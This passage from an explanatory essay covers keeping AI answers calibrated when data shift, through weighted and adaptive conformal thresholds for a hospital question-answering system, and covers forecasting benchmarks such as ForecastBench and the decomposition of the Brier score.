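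Statisticians have extended conformal methods to changing data, but each extension involves a tradeoff. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues (2019) give some past questions more weight than others. Suppose 10 of 100 past questions were about children, and the hospital now expects half of its questions to be about children. Each past question about a child should then count five times, and each one about an adult about 0.56 times. This restores the guarantee if only the mix of questions has changed and the system is as reliable on each type as before. But because ten questions now carry half the weight, the 100 questions provide only about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Weighting also can't help with a type of question that doesn't appear in the record.

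The hospital may not know how the mix of questions has changed. It could give more weight to recent questions, as Barber and colleagues proposed in a later paper, but the guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how far the data have drifted, which nobody can observe directly. Or it could assume that the change is no larger than some limit and prepare for the worst case within it. The system will then abstain more often, and the guarantee holds only if the actual change stays within that limit.

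Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès (2021) proposed a method that adjusts as results come in and needs no assumption about how the questions change. The hospital could use it by raising its threshold by 1.9 points whenever the system gives a wrong answer and lowering it by 0.1 points after any other question, but never below zero. Nineteen decreases offset one increase, which keeps wrong answers to about one question in 20.

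This works even if someone chooses the questions to cause trouble. The threshold starts at 88%, and once it reaches 100% the system stops answering, so it can never climb above 101.9%. That leaves room for only about seven more errors than the 5% rate allows:

errors ≤ 0.05 × number of questions + (101.9 − 88)/2.

The system will therefore give at most 11 wrong answers in the first 100 questions and at most 56 in the first 1,000, whatever the questions are.

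But the hospital has to find out whether each answer was right before the system takes the next question. If the results arrive a month late, the system can make errors for a month before the threshold changes. The rule can also keep errors within its limit by making the system useless. On a subject where every answer is confident and wrong, the threshold rises until the system stops answering, drops slowly until it answers again, and rises after the next mistake. The guarantee also covers only the total number of errors, so they can all fall on the first few patients who ask about the new drug.

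### Questions that have no answer yet

Forecasting is a cleaner test of calibration on new questions, because a model can't have memorised the result of an election that hasn't happened. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, regularly collects questions about future events from prediction markets and data such as economic statistics. Models and people submit probabilities, and the institute scores them when the outcomes are known.

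In October 2025, the institute reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. It extended the trend and estimated that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, give or take about a year. GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025, so its score is a poor guide to how well the strongest models of 2026 perform.

A Brier score also doesn't reveal who is better calibrated. As Ovadia and colleagues explain, it has three parts:

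Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

*Uncertainty* depends only on how often the events happen. *Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. *Reliability*, despite its name, measures miscalibration. If 40% of the events happen, the uncertainty is 0.24.

| Forecaster | Resolution | Reliability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |
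| B | 0.14 | 0 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

B is perfectly calibrated but has a little less information than A. C has as much information as A, but its probabilities are typically off by 14 percentage points. A gap of 0.02 between models and superforecasters could come from either less information or worse calibration.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and combined several forecasts from versions of GPT-4. Its Brier score was 0.179, worse than the 0.149 achieved by the crowd on forecasting websites. The system did worse where the crowd was nearly certain, because it seldom gave very high or very low probabilities. The researchers suspected that safety training had taught the model to hedge. Models have the opposite problem, overconfidence, on Humanity's Last Exam, so a correction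 that lowered confidence across the board would have made these forecasts worse.

Forecasting questions are new to a model only in that nobody knew the answers when it was trained. Its training text described thousands of earlier elections, interest rate decisions and football matches, so it can start from how often similar events have happened. A model that is calibrated on such questions may still be overconfident about a new drug, which has no such history. Many forecasts also depend on the same event, so one surprise can make a model look badly calibrated on dozens of questions. For example, an unexpected war can move oil prices, exchange rates and elections together.

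Forecasting supplies the outcomes that the adaptive threshold needs. For questions that resolve within days, a system could adjust its threshold almost as quickly as a weather forecaster gets feedback. For a question about the next decade, by the time the answer arrived, the threshold would still reflect the errors of much older models.
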